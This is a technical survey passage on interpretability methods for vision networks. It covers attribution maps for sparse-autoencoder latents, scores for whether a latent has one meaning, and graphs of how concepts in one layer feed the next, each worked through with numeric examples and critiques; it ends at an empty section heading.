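Han and colleagues use values from before the ReLU because channels that end up at zero also carry information. To demonstrate this, they recorded which units were on and off while a network classified a picture, then imposed the same pattern while feeding in an empty image. ResNet-50 still chose the original picture's class out of 1,000 in 57% of cases, compared with 74% normally.

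A sharing ratio explains a whole patch vector, but a researcher may want to explain only one concept's reading. If a concept's reading direction is (1, 0), the patch vector (3, 4) has a reading of 3. All of that reading comes from the first position, yet that position's sharing ratio is only 0.36. Kim and colleagues label each k-means concept by the maps of the patch vectors nearest to its centre. This reduces the problem, because the concept accounts for more of those vectors than of others. When an SAE latent explains only a small part of a patch vector, attributing the latent's own activation would be safer.

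The published tests of sharing ratios use heat maps for classes rather than for concepts. On 752 pictures with outlined objects, sharing ratios placed 58% of ResNet-50's positive attribution inside the object, compared with 38% for integrated gradients, which averages gradients as the input goes from blank to full strength. But when Han and colleagues blanked random sets of 200 pixels, the pixel-level maps only weakly predicted how much the class score fell (a correlation of 0.08). Maps at a resolution of 28 by 28 did better, at 0.14, so a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate.

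### Active tokens far from their evidence

Attention mixes information between tokens from the first layer on, so DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents could respond to an animal without being active on it. Kim and colleagues' dictionaries for CLIP contain similar cases. In one picture, latent 6824, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for it was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere. Another latent, "Yawning animal", was active on scattered patches with no obvious connection to yawning.

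To estimate how common this is, Han and colleagues (2025) examined the first 100 latents in each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. They marked a latent as non-localised if its most active patches didn't match the evidence identified by attribution. Such latents were scarce before layer 9, and the few in those layers were active only on the class token. The share of non-localised latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Top patches are therefore a reasonable guide to most latents even in that layer, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

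Image evidence is harder to locate for a latent in the class token, because that token doesn't correspond to any one patch. The top images show which images activate the latent most strongly, but there is no patch to mark in them. This matters particularly for CLIP, which keeps only the class token after its last layer, projects it into a space shared with text, and compares it with a caption (*From What to How*, 2025). The patch tokens can affect the result only through the class token.

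*CFM* (2026) avoids the class token by applying a Matryoshka SAE to each patch token in CLIP's last layer. It uses adjusted patch features because CLIP's own are noisy. This gives every concept a location, but the image evidence for a patch token's concepts is not always in that patch.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

For transformers, Kim and colleagues use attention-aware relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AttnLRP*. It starts with the activation to be explained and passes this amount, called relevance, backwards through the network. At a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

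$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $W_{ij}$ is its weight for unit $j$. If an activation of 2 is the sum of 3 from one input and −1 from another, the inputs receive 3 and −1.

Attention needs an additional rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture: how much one token attends to another, and the content it takes from that token. AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each. The half for the content goes to the token that supplied it. The other half goes back through the softmax, the function that turns comparisons between tokens into attention weights, to the tokens being compared. A patch can therefore receive relevance for attracting attention as well as for supplying content. The calculation takes about as long as a single backward pass, the benchmark used in *AttnLRP*. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based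 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that a programmer can implement the calculation as the gradient times the input, after modifying a few nonlinear steps.

Kim and colleagues call their procedure for latents Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE):

1. Choose a latent and find the images that activate it most.
2. In each image, take the latent's activation on its strongest token, or on the class token.
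3. Pass this activation back through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer to the input patches.
4. Combine the values for each patch's channels into one score.
5. Compare the highest-scoring regions across the images and look for what they have in common.

The fourth step can change which patch ranks higher. Suppose one patch has channel scores of (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4). Adding the channels gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch ranks higher. Kim and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of scores, which gives 1.41 and 0.57 and reverses the order. They use a similar example to argue for sharing ratios, but their transformer maps also depend on how the channel scores are combined. The length also ignores signs, so a patch that suppresses the latent can look like one that activates it.

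### The insertion test on CLIP

Kim and colleagues tested the maps on CLIP ViT-L/14, with a separate Matryoshka SAE for each layer. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds patches in order of importance while recording the latent's activation. A better ranking restores the activation with fewer patches, which gives a larger area under the curve.

For example, suppose a picture has four patches and a latent is active only when both the pills and a frowning face are visible. Inserting the patches in the order pills, face, floor, wall gives activations of 0, 1, 1 and 1 after each step, an average of 0.75. Someone who ranked the patches by the latent's activation might insert the floor and wall first, which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.25.

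Kim and colleagues compared the activation ranking with four attribution methods: AttnLRP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by running the network on many different subsets of patches. AttnLRP did best, with integrated gradients close behind, and the attribution maps generally beat the activation ranking across the layers. Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that attribution gave a modest improvement even for localised latents.

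The test shows CLIP a few patches on a blank background, which look like nothing in its training data, so a latent may respond to them differently than it would to a natural picture. The test also measures whether the chosen patches are enough to activate the latent, not whether they are necessary. The 2025 version of the method was called "Causal Feature Explanation", but Kim and colleagues have since dropped the word "causal" and say they do not claim formal causal identification.

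The maps still made several latents much easier to name. The patches where latent 14 in layer 22 was most active seemed arbitrary. But its maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so Kim and colleagues named it "Three". For a latent in layer 20, the top patches came from scenes with knights, and the maps narrowed this down to the metal of the armour. The maps for a class-token latent covered green areas throughout each picture.

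### What depends on the attribution method

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products can assign different relevances to the inputs of the same function, depending on the order of the calculation. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. The rule gives these inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies 2 by 3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies 3 by 4.

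They also compared AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and measures the change in the output. When the language model BERT was tested on short film reviews, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out. An older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the content, reached 0.52. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients, which came second on CLIP, had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

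These results come from text, and Kim and colleagues did not include CP-LRP in their comparison, so it is unclear which variant is better for vision latents. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. If forty patches are green, removing any one of them will barely affect a latent for green images. Removing larger regions reduces this problem. Leave-one-out is practical for a few pictures, since a grid of 256 patches needs only 257 runs.

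Removing regions can also show whether a latent requires two features together or just adds their contributions, which the maps cannot show. Han and colleagues say that "Despair" requires both spilled pills and a frowning face. Suppose the pills and the face each have strength 1. A latent that multiplies the two strengths has an activation of 1, and so does a latent that averages them. AttnLRP and integrated gradients give the pills and the face 0.5 each in both cases. Covering the pills lowers the first latent's activation to 0 but the second's only to 0.5.

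### Clear maps for a direction with several meanings

A polysemantic direction can have a clear map for every picture, because each map shows only the evidence in that picture. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars would probably have maps that correctly highlight a cat's face in one image and the front of a car in another.

"Three" is less clear-cut, because a group of three animals and a printed digit look nothing alike and a person has to infer the connection. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and the word "three" could describe either, so a single concept is plausible. The same maps would also fit a latent that combines a detector for small groups with one for the digit. Pictures of two dogs, four dogs and other digits would help separate these possibilities. Maps for images with weaker activations would also help, because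 the strongest activations may all come from the same meaning.

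## Testing whether a direction has one meaning

A dictionary may contain 32,000 latents, too many to check by looking at images and maps, so researchers have developed scores that a program can calculate for every latent. Most of these scores test whether the inputs that activate a latent have something in common. They compare different things (whole images, the evidence within them, human labels or written descriptions), so a latent can do well on one test and badly on another.

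### Similarity between whole images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measure how similar a latent's images are to one another. They use a separate image encoder, DINOv2, to turn each image into a vector, and take the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair. They also rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations:

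$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

Take three images with rescaled activations of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Pair | Product of activations | Similarity | Product × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Sum | 1.09 | | 0.749 |

The score is 0.749 / 1.09 = 0.69. If the two strongest images had a similarity of only 0.2, it would fall to 0.19. The third image has little effect on the score in either case.

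The score assumes that the encoder gives similar embeddings to images of one concept, so it depends on how varied a concept's images are as well as on how many concepts activate the latent. Suppose a latent is equally active on 90 pictures of cats and 10 of cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them. It scores 0.67, compared with 0.8 for cats alone. A latent for stripes has only one meaning, but its images might have an average similarity of 0.3, which would give it a much lower score.

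Pach and colleagues compared neurons and SAE latents at five points in CLIP ViT-L/14. The best neuron scored 0.01 at every point. With one latent per neuron, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in BatchTopK SAEs and between 0.82 and 0.86 in Matryoshka SAEs. In the final layer, about 90% of the latents in an SAE of that size also scored higher than the neurons. Scores rose overall as the dictionary grew to four latents per neuron. With 64 per neuron, the best latent reached 1.00 at every point, but scores were lower overall than with one per neuron.

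The rescaling puts neurons at a disadvantage. A transformer's neurons can be negative, so an image with an unremarkable activation may end up at 0.5 instead of 0. Suppose a neuron's rescaled activation is 1 for 100 pictures of koalas and 0.5 for 49,900 other pictures. The pairs of koala pictures have a total weight of 4,950, and the pairs of other pictures about 311 million. The neuron would score about the same as a random collection of images, even though its strongest activations are all for koalas. An SAE latent avoids this because it is exactly zero on most images. The comparison is therefore good evidence that latents are more selective than neurons, but it doesn't show that every neuron's top images are a mixture.

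The scores of 1.00 also need checking, because a latent that is active on just two nearly identical images scores about 1. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a latent, so it helps to report each latent's score with the number of images that activate it.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people two sets of images and asking which was more focused on one concept. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, with three answers to each. The majority answer matched the score on 82.8% of questions. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, so small differences in the score mean little. The study also doesn't show that a low-scoring latent has several meanings, because the participants were judging whether images look alike.

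The score depends only on when a latent is active, so it doesn't test the latent's writing direction. Pach and colleagues tested that direction separately by increasing one latent at a time in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Across 100 latents, the expected concept appeared in 48.7% of the answers. Increasing one latent for golden retrievers could produce answers about any kind of dog. LLaVA's language model may not distinguish the breeds, however, so such answers don't prove that the latent itself is vague.

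### A score without an outside encoder

The MonoSemanticity score also depends on the encoder used to compute image similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between images of 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 (a vision-language model) and 0.52 for CLIP. A score of 0.55 would therefore be close to chance with CLIP and far above it with DINOv3. When Filus and Pokuciński scored the same latents with all three encoders, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

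Their alternative, the Tversky score, describes each image by the latents that are active on it. A latent counts as active if it exceeds its own average activation in the training data. For images $n$ and $m$ with sets of active latents $B_n$ and $B_m$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|},$$

the number of latents the images share, divided by the number active on either. A latent's score is the average of this similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which the latent is active. The name comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose model of similarity can also give different weights to the features that only one of two objects has.

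Suppose a latent for wings is active on three pictures. Two show birds and have the active latents {wings, beak, feathers, sky} and {wings, beak, feathers, branch}. The third shows an aircraft and has {wings, metal, runway}. The two bird pictures share three of five latents, a similarity of 0.6. Each bird picture shares one of six with the aircraft picture, a similarity of 0.17. The wings latent's score is the average over the three pairs, 0.31. It would be 0.6 if the latent were active only on the two bird pictures.

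As the example shows, the score is reliable only when a concept usually appears in the same surroundings. Colours and textures appear in many settings, so their latents will tend to score low. A latent that mixes beaks and feathers could score high because the two usually occur together. Duplicate latents can also raise the score. If the dictionary had three identical latents for wings, the similarity between the first bird and the aircraft would rise from 0.17 to 0.38.

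SAEs that allow different numbers of active latents are also hard to compare. If two images each have 10 active latents and share only the one being tested, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents each, it is 1/127, or less than 0.01. This may partly explain why TopK SAEs with $k = 10$ had clearly higher Tversky scores than those with larger $k$.

Filus and Pokuciński compared the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores in 18 SAEs for each model. For DINOv3, the two scores ranked latents similarly, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They also trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents and removed the latents with the largest weights for a class. SAEs with higher average scores lost more accuracy on that class. With four latents removed, the correlation between average score and lost accuracy for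 CLIP was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, the MonoSemanticity score had a slightly stronger correlation. These correlations with lost accuracy may partly reflect $k$, the number of latents an SAE uses per image. If an SAE uses only ten, each one carries more of the information, so removing a few lowers accuracy more.

### Comparing only the evidence

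Both scores compare whole pictures, so they poorly suit a latent that responds to something small. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the C² score, which compares only the parts of the pictures that activate the latent. The paper also introduces a classifier whose concept contributions add up exactly to the class score.

1. For each image, calculate an attribution map that shows how much each position contributed to the latent's activation, and scale the map to sum to 1.
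2. Use DINOv2 to calculate a feature vector for every position, and subtract the average vector over the whole dataset.
3. Average the image's feature vectors, weighted by the map.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of these averages for each pair of images, multiply it by the latent's activations on both, and add up the results. The latent's activations are first scaled to sum to 1 over the dataset.
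5. Subtract the result for a random concept with random maps.

Suppose two pictures show helmets, one on a road and one in a stadium, and the helmet fills a tenth of each picture. Suppose also that DINOv2 represents helmet as (1, 0, 0), road as (0, 1, 0) and stadium as (0, 0, 1). The plain averages for the two pictures are (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9), with a similarity of 0.01. If the maps place 90% of their weight on the helmet, the averages become (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), with a similarity of 0.99.

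The fifth step removes the chance level that makes MonoSemanticity scores from different encoders hard to compare. The C² score also treats rare latents differently. It leaves out pairs of an image with itself but doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so a latent that is active only on two near-duplicates can't get a perfect score. Before the last step, a latent that is equally active on two images can score at most 0.5, and one that is equally active on ten can score at most 0.9.

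The approach needs no labels for the parts of objects. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues argue that these labels don't cover many of a network's concepts. In their examples, the labels had no category for a ship's mast and were too coarse for the blaze on a dog's face. Their classifier's SAE latents averaged 0.37 on the C² score, while its channels averaged 0.09.

In a separate study, 38 volunteers rated the latents as easier to interpret than channels. Adding attribution maps raised the ratings of early-layer latents by about half a point out of five. Part of that increase may be due to chance, because the comparison seems to cover only latents that were rated low without maps, and some of those ratings would have risen on a second try anyway.

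The C² score relies on the maps being correct. They are exact for this classifier, but for an ordinary network the score depends on the attribution method. The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity, so the CLIP latent "Three", which responded to groups of three and to the printed digit, would probably score badly even with perfect maps.

### Human labels and edited pictures

When a dataset has human labels for a concept, researchers can compare a latent with those labels directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (ECCV 2026), using labels for bird attributes and for objects in everyday scenes. They counted a latent as present in an image if its activation was above zero, and calculated the F1 score between the latent and each label.

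An SAE may split one concept over several latents, so latents are also tested in combination. Suppose 20 of 100 birds have a striped belly. Latent A is active on 10 of them and on no other bird. Latent B is active on 8 of the other 10 striped-bellied birds and on two birds without a striped belly. Using both latents identifies 18 of the 20 striped-bellied birds, while A alone identifies 10.

| Latents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
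|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A or B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The procedure picks the latent that best matches the label, removes the images that latent covers, and looks for the latent that best matches the remaining images. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the F1 score or, in the main experiments, after three latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing latents by a version of F1 that favours precision, because other latents can make up for one latent's low recall.

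With enough latents, some will match a label by chance, so the researchers subtract the result for an untrained SAE of the same size. A latent can also match the wrong label because two features often appear together in the data. If striped birds usually sit on branches, a branch latent will match the "striped belly" label. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For example, they changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

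Their perturbation score, TAPAScore, is the average change in the latents for the added attribute minus the average change in the latents for the removed attribute. Suppose that in ten pairs, the latents for "spotted" switch on in six and off in one, while those for "solid" switch off in three. The average changes are +0.5 and −0.3, so the score is 0.8 out of a possible 2. A branch latent that matched one of these labels by coincidence would not change.

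When Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, the matching score fell clearly and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. The average MonoSemanticity score hardly changed. An untrained latent still has a random direction, and images far along any direction may be somewhat alike. This is a serious problem for comparing SAEs by their average scores, but less of a problem for ranking latents within one dictionary, which is closer to what the score's user study tested.

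Dictionaries that matched better did not always score better on the edited pictures. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. For everyday scenes, the perturbation score also fell in the largest dictionaries for three of the four SAE types. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, but they tested only 128 to 4,096 latents, and the best size will depend on how varied the images are.

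Tests based on labels cover only the listed concepts, so a latent for anything else gets no credit, however clear its meaning. Counting every activation above zero also lowers the score of a latent that responds weakly to other things, even if a higher threshold would separate its concept well. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately, because they don't consider a latent properly separated if its meaning depends on how strongly it activates.

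### Predicting activations from a description

An automatic interpretation score tests a written description of a latent by using it to predict the latent's activations. Researchers developed this approach for language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision in September 2026. It has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch vectors.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a vision-language model write a caption for each cell.
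3. Find the ten images that activate a latent most. Show a language model the captions from five of them with the latent's activation in each cell, and ask what the active cells have in common.
4. Give the language model this description and the captions from the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

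The test assumes that a caption of the active cell mentions the evidence. This fails for non-localised latents such as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" latents, for which the captions would describe grass and sky instead of the animal. The captions also leave out more abstract concepts, because the captioning model was told to describe only visible textures, shapes and colours. The captions do carry information about the latents, since shuffling them in one test reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero.

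A latent's second meaning can go unnoticed. If the ten images that activate the latent most strongly all show branches, but some that activate it less strongly show antlers, the label "branches" will probably still score well, because five random images are unlikely to include antlers.

To compare the scores with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 people a similar task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. They compared how well the people and the language model predicted the activations on each image. The correlation was 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), leaving out six images on which the latent was not active. The result is encouraging but weak, because the interval allows for almost no agreement and treats the 14 images as independent although they come from only two latents. Both latents also had clear meanings, so the study doesn't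 show whether people and the language model would agree about an unclear one.

### Latents that contribute most

An average over a whole dictionary weights all latents equally, whether they rarely matter or dominate many activation vectors. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose dominance-aware evaluation, which accounts for this difference. A latent's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation. If four latents have activations of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6.

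They average each latent's dominance over many inputs, sort the latents into four equal groups by that average, and test a sample from each group. A language model sees a latent's description and three inputs with low, medium and high activation, and has to rank the inputs by activation. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. A description that fits only the strongest examples is more likely to fail here than in the vision test, which uses random images, because every question includes a medium and a low activation.

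Zhang and Wang applied this to more than 600 SAEs for language models. The descriptions of the most dominant quarter of latents produced the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The average difference was small, and two of the seven SAE types showed no such difference, but for TopK and BatchTopK it was about five or six percentage points. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, which they define as pairs of writing directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

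Some of these duplicates are active in different contexts but have the same effect, a pattern the researchers call feature sharding. In a language model, one latent was active around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity was 0.21 between their reading directions and 0.74 between their writing directions. Adding either writing direction to the activations changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Judging by their top examples, the two latents would seem to represent separate concepts, although later layers receive almost the same signal from both.

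The same method works for vision models, although these figures don't carry over directly. A researcher can group vision latents by dominance and calculate any of the scores for each group. Suppose four latents have dominances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Their plain average score is 0.6, but their average weighted by dominance is 0.4. The weighted average is more relevant to tracing a prediction, because the dominant latents will often account for most of the attribution.

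### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the automatic interpretation score, the MonoSemanticity score and several standard measures for 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. The automatic score and the MonoSemanticity score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure. The table gives the results for DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes.

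| SAE type | Share of latents active | Explained variance | MonoSemanticity | Automatic interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with an L1 penalty | 50% | 0.93 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.43 |

Matching pursuit had the best automatic score but the worst MonoSemanticity score. The study found strong correlations only among three measures: how many latents are active, how similar the atoms are to one another, and how close the atoms are to real activations. Sparser SAEs had more similar atoms, whereas the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis predicts that sparse activity and nearly orthogonal directions occur together.

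The low scores are weak evidence about SAEs in general, because only the matching pursuit SAEs were at all sparse. In all the combinations, the plain SAEs had about half their latents active at once and the TopK SAEs about a fifth, compared with 0.025% in the DINOv2 dictionary described earlier. A latent that is active on half of all patches can hardly represent one specific concept. The matching pursuit SAEs had the highest automatic scores in most combinations.

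The very low MonoSemanticity scores probably have another cause. Chiaburu and colleagues trained their SAEs on patches, but the score compares whole images, so they use a latent's highest value across all patches as its activation for the image. DINOv2 has 256 patches per image. If patches were independent, a latent active on 0.8% of them would be active somewhere in almost 90% of images. Patches in the same image are related, so the true share is lower, but many of the compared images would still have little in common.

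The correlations also describe averages over whole SAEs, and the 27 combinations fall into three groups with very different sparsity, so much of the pattern could come from differences between the three SAE types. The study gives good reason not to choose an SAE by a single score. It doesn't show that different scores would identify different latents as the clearest in one dictionary, and for DINOv3 the MonoSemanticity and Tversky scores mostly identified the same ones.

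### Which tests to combine

| Purpose | Tests to combine |
|---|---|
| Choosing latents to look at in a large dictionary | MonoSemanticity score minus the encoder's average similarity, the Tversky score, and the number of images that activate each latent |
| Naming a latent | Attribution maps and the C² score, then a description tested on new images with high, medium and low activations |
| Showing that a latent detects a known concept | Matching with human labels, then pictures edited to change only that concept |
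| Comparing dictionaries | Label matching and edited pictures, with an untrained SAE as the baseline and the same number of active latents |
| Preparing to trace concepts across layers | Any of the above, calculated separately for the most dominant latents, and a search for similar writing directions |

For latents trained on patches, the C² score is a better choice than the two whole-image scores in the first row if a reliable attribution method is available. When the scores for a latent conflict, it helps to look first at the images on which they differ. For instance, a high Tversky score with a low MonoSemanticity score may mean that duplicate latents are raising the similarity.

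If a concept has no labels, you can still test it with 20 or 30 edited pairs, such as pictures with and without the third dog for the "Three" latent.

None of these tests shows whether a latent has one role in the network's computation, because they can't detect separate paths like those for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Finding them requires comparing, across many images, the attributions from latents in earlier layers.

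## Measuring how concepts in one layer feed concepts in the next

A concept graph collects such attributions. Its nodes are concept vectors from several layers, and each edge's weight measures how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. To build the graph, a researcher chooses the images, finds concept vectors in each layer, and defines "contributes". The choice of definition can greatly change the graph, because reasonable definitions give different weights for the same pair of concepts.

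### The Visual Concept Connectome

TCAV links concepts in one layer to a class score. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extends it to link concepts in any pair of layers. The method needs about 50 images of a class and a list of layers, but no labelled concepts.

1. Segment each image from the top layer down. In the highest chosen layer, cluster the positions of the grid by their patch vectors. Scale each segment up to the grid of the layer below, cluster again inside it, and continue downwards. A segment that covers a whole lorry might split into cab, wheels and crane.
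2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, set everything outside it to zero, and run it through the network up to its own layer. This removes the context that a patch vector would otherwise include.
3. Average the resulting grid into one vector per segment. Group the segments of all the images with k-means, using 25 clusters per layer, and drop the clusters with few images. The remaining centres are the nodes.
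4. For each earlier concept, train a CAV (the normal of a linear classifier) to separate its segments from random images.
5. For each segment of a later concept, calculate whether a small step along the earlier concept's CAV moves the later layer closer to the later concept's centre. The edge weight is the share of segments for which it does.
6. Use 20 sets of random images to test whether the weight differs from 0.5, and drop the edge if it doesn't.

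Kowal and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 interlayer testing with CAVs. Edges from the last chosen layer to the class use the ordinary TCAV score. Building a graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and a graph of every layer takes about 36 hours.

In a graph of VGG16 for the class "tow truck", the concepts "wheels" and "asphalt" feed a concept that looks like a wheel on the road. Across architectures, the last layer usually has only about two concepts per class, one for the object and one for its background.

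### The sign of the gradient

Let $z$ be the earlier layer's activations for a segment $x$, $h$ the part of the network between the two layers, $q$ the later concept's centre and $v$ the earlier concept's CAV. The sensitivity is printed as

$$S(x) = \nabla_z \,\lVert h(z) - q \rVert_2 \cdot v,$$

and the edge weight is the share of segments for which $S(x) > 0$.

This formula has the wrong sign. Kowal and colleagues say that a positive score means moving closer to the centre, but the formula gives a negative score in that case. Suppose the later layer has a single neuron, the centre is at 5, and a segment's activation is 3. A step along the CAV raises the activation to 4, so the distance to the centre falls from 2 to 1 and the gradient is −1. The segment is then counted as evidence against a contribution. Putting a minus sign in front of the gradient corrects this. The pseudocode also counts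 scores above 1 instead of above 0, which would make the weights depend on the scale of the activations.

Both may be errors in the write-up that did not affect the experiments. The t-test would not reveal a reversed sign, because it is two-sided and 0.2 is as far from 0.5 as 0.8 is.

Using distance has a deeper problem that correcting the sign does not fix. Suppose a later concept has four segments with values of 3, 4, 6 and 7, so its centre is 5. If the earlier concept raises all four values by the same amount, the first two move closer to the centre and the last two move further away. The edge weight is then 0.5, the value for no connection, even though the earlier concept strengthens the later one in every segment. Because the centre is the average of the segments, some of them will nearly always lie beyond it. The weight can differ clearly from 0.5 only if the effect varies between segments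 or the cluster is lopsided. Measuring the change in the dot product with the later concept's direction would avoid this problem.

The average weights for ResNet-50 are consistent with this problem.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Concepts per class | Average weight of edges to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| 4 (edges to the class) | 3.0 | 0.92 |

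An average near 0.5 could also come from a mixture of high and low weights, so the table doesn't prove that distance is the cause. It also doesn't support the conclusion that connections are stronger in later layers, because only the last row uses the TCAV score. As explained earlier, that score can only be 0 or 1 in ResNet-50's last stage, so 0.92 is mostly the share of concepts that point towards the class.

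### How well the edge weights were validated

To validate the weights, Kowal and colleagues calculated each concept's average path strength by averaging the weights along each path from the concept to the class, then averaging across the paths. If a concept has one path with weights of 0.8 and 0.9 and another with weights of 0.4 and 0.7, the paths average 0.85 and 0.55, so the concept's strength is 0.70. They compared each concept's strength with the sum of the class scores that the network gives to the concept's segments on their own, and found a positive correlation in six models, including VGG16 and a vision transformer.

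The correlation is weak evidence for the edges between concepts. Every path ends in an edge to the class, and the TCAV score on that edge already measures the concept's effect on the class score. That last edge alone could produce the correlation, even if the other edges were noise or had the wrong sign. Averaging the weights along a path also hides gaps, since a broken path with weights of 1 and 0 still averages 0.5. Because the class scores are summed, a concept with more segments tends to have a higher total.

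The evidence for the nodes is better. Subtracting one randomly chosen concept from each of four layers lowered accuracy faster than subtracting random directions did. The segments also grew from 4% of the picture in ResNet-50's first stage to 48% in its last, consistent with the growth of receptive fields, though the top-down procedure largely guarantees this. Neither result shows that one concept feeds another, which would require changing the earlier concept and measuring the later one.

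### The Interlayer Concept Graph

Kim and colleagues make this kind of change in their Interlayer Concept Graph. Its nodes come from the whole dataset rather than from one class. In ResNet-50, each layer has its own set of nodes, which are the cluster centres from the bisecting k-means described earlier.

The first step expresses each patch vector $x_p$ as a sparse combination of the concept vectors in its layer, the columns of a matrix $V$. Lasso finds the coefficients by minimising

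$$\tfrac12 \lVert x_p - V u_p \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert u_p \rVert_1,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts active. The coefficients for all positions form a matrix $U$, so the layer's activations are approximately $\hat X = U V^\top$.

Each layer has thousands of concepts, so the next step is to select which ones to show. Kim and colleagues attribute the class score to each concept's coefficients and sum these attributions over all positions. Their published graph shows the five most important concepts per class in each layer, plus three that the classes share.

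To calculate an edge from concept $q$ in layer $a$ to concept $t$ in layer $b$, they copy the part of the network between the two layers and feed it the approximation $\hat X^a$. This produces a vector $\tilde x^b_i$ at each position $i$ of layer $b$. The alignment score measures how well these vectors match the later concept:

$$S_{ab} = \sum_i u^b_{it}\, \cos(\tilde x^b_i, v^b_t).$$

The coefficient $u^b_{it}$ gives more weight to positions where the later concept is strong. For example, if the coefficients at two positions are 2 and 1, and the cosines are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1.

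The edge weight is the share of this score that integrated gradients assign to concept $q$, added up over the positions $p$ of the earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{ICAT}(q \to t) = \sum_p u^a_{pq} \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S_{ab}}{\partial u^a_{pq}}\right|_{\alpha \hat X^a} d\alpha.$$

Interlayer concept attribution (ICAT) scales the earlier layer's activations, rather than the input picture, from zero ($\alpha = 0$) to full strength ($\alpha = 1$). In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a few dozen values of $\alpha$ and averages the results.

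The weights describe how the network processes the approximation $\hat X^a$, which had large reconstruction errors when the concepts came from k-means. Running the rest of the network on $\hat X^a$ shows whether it still predicts the same class, which is worth checking before trusting a graph.

### Cosine or dot product

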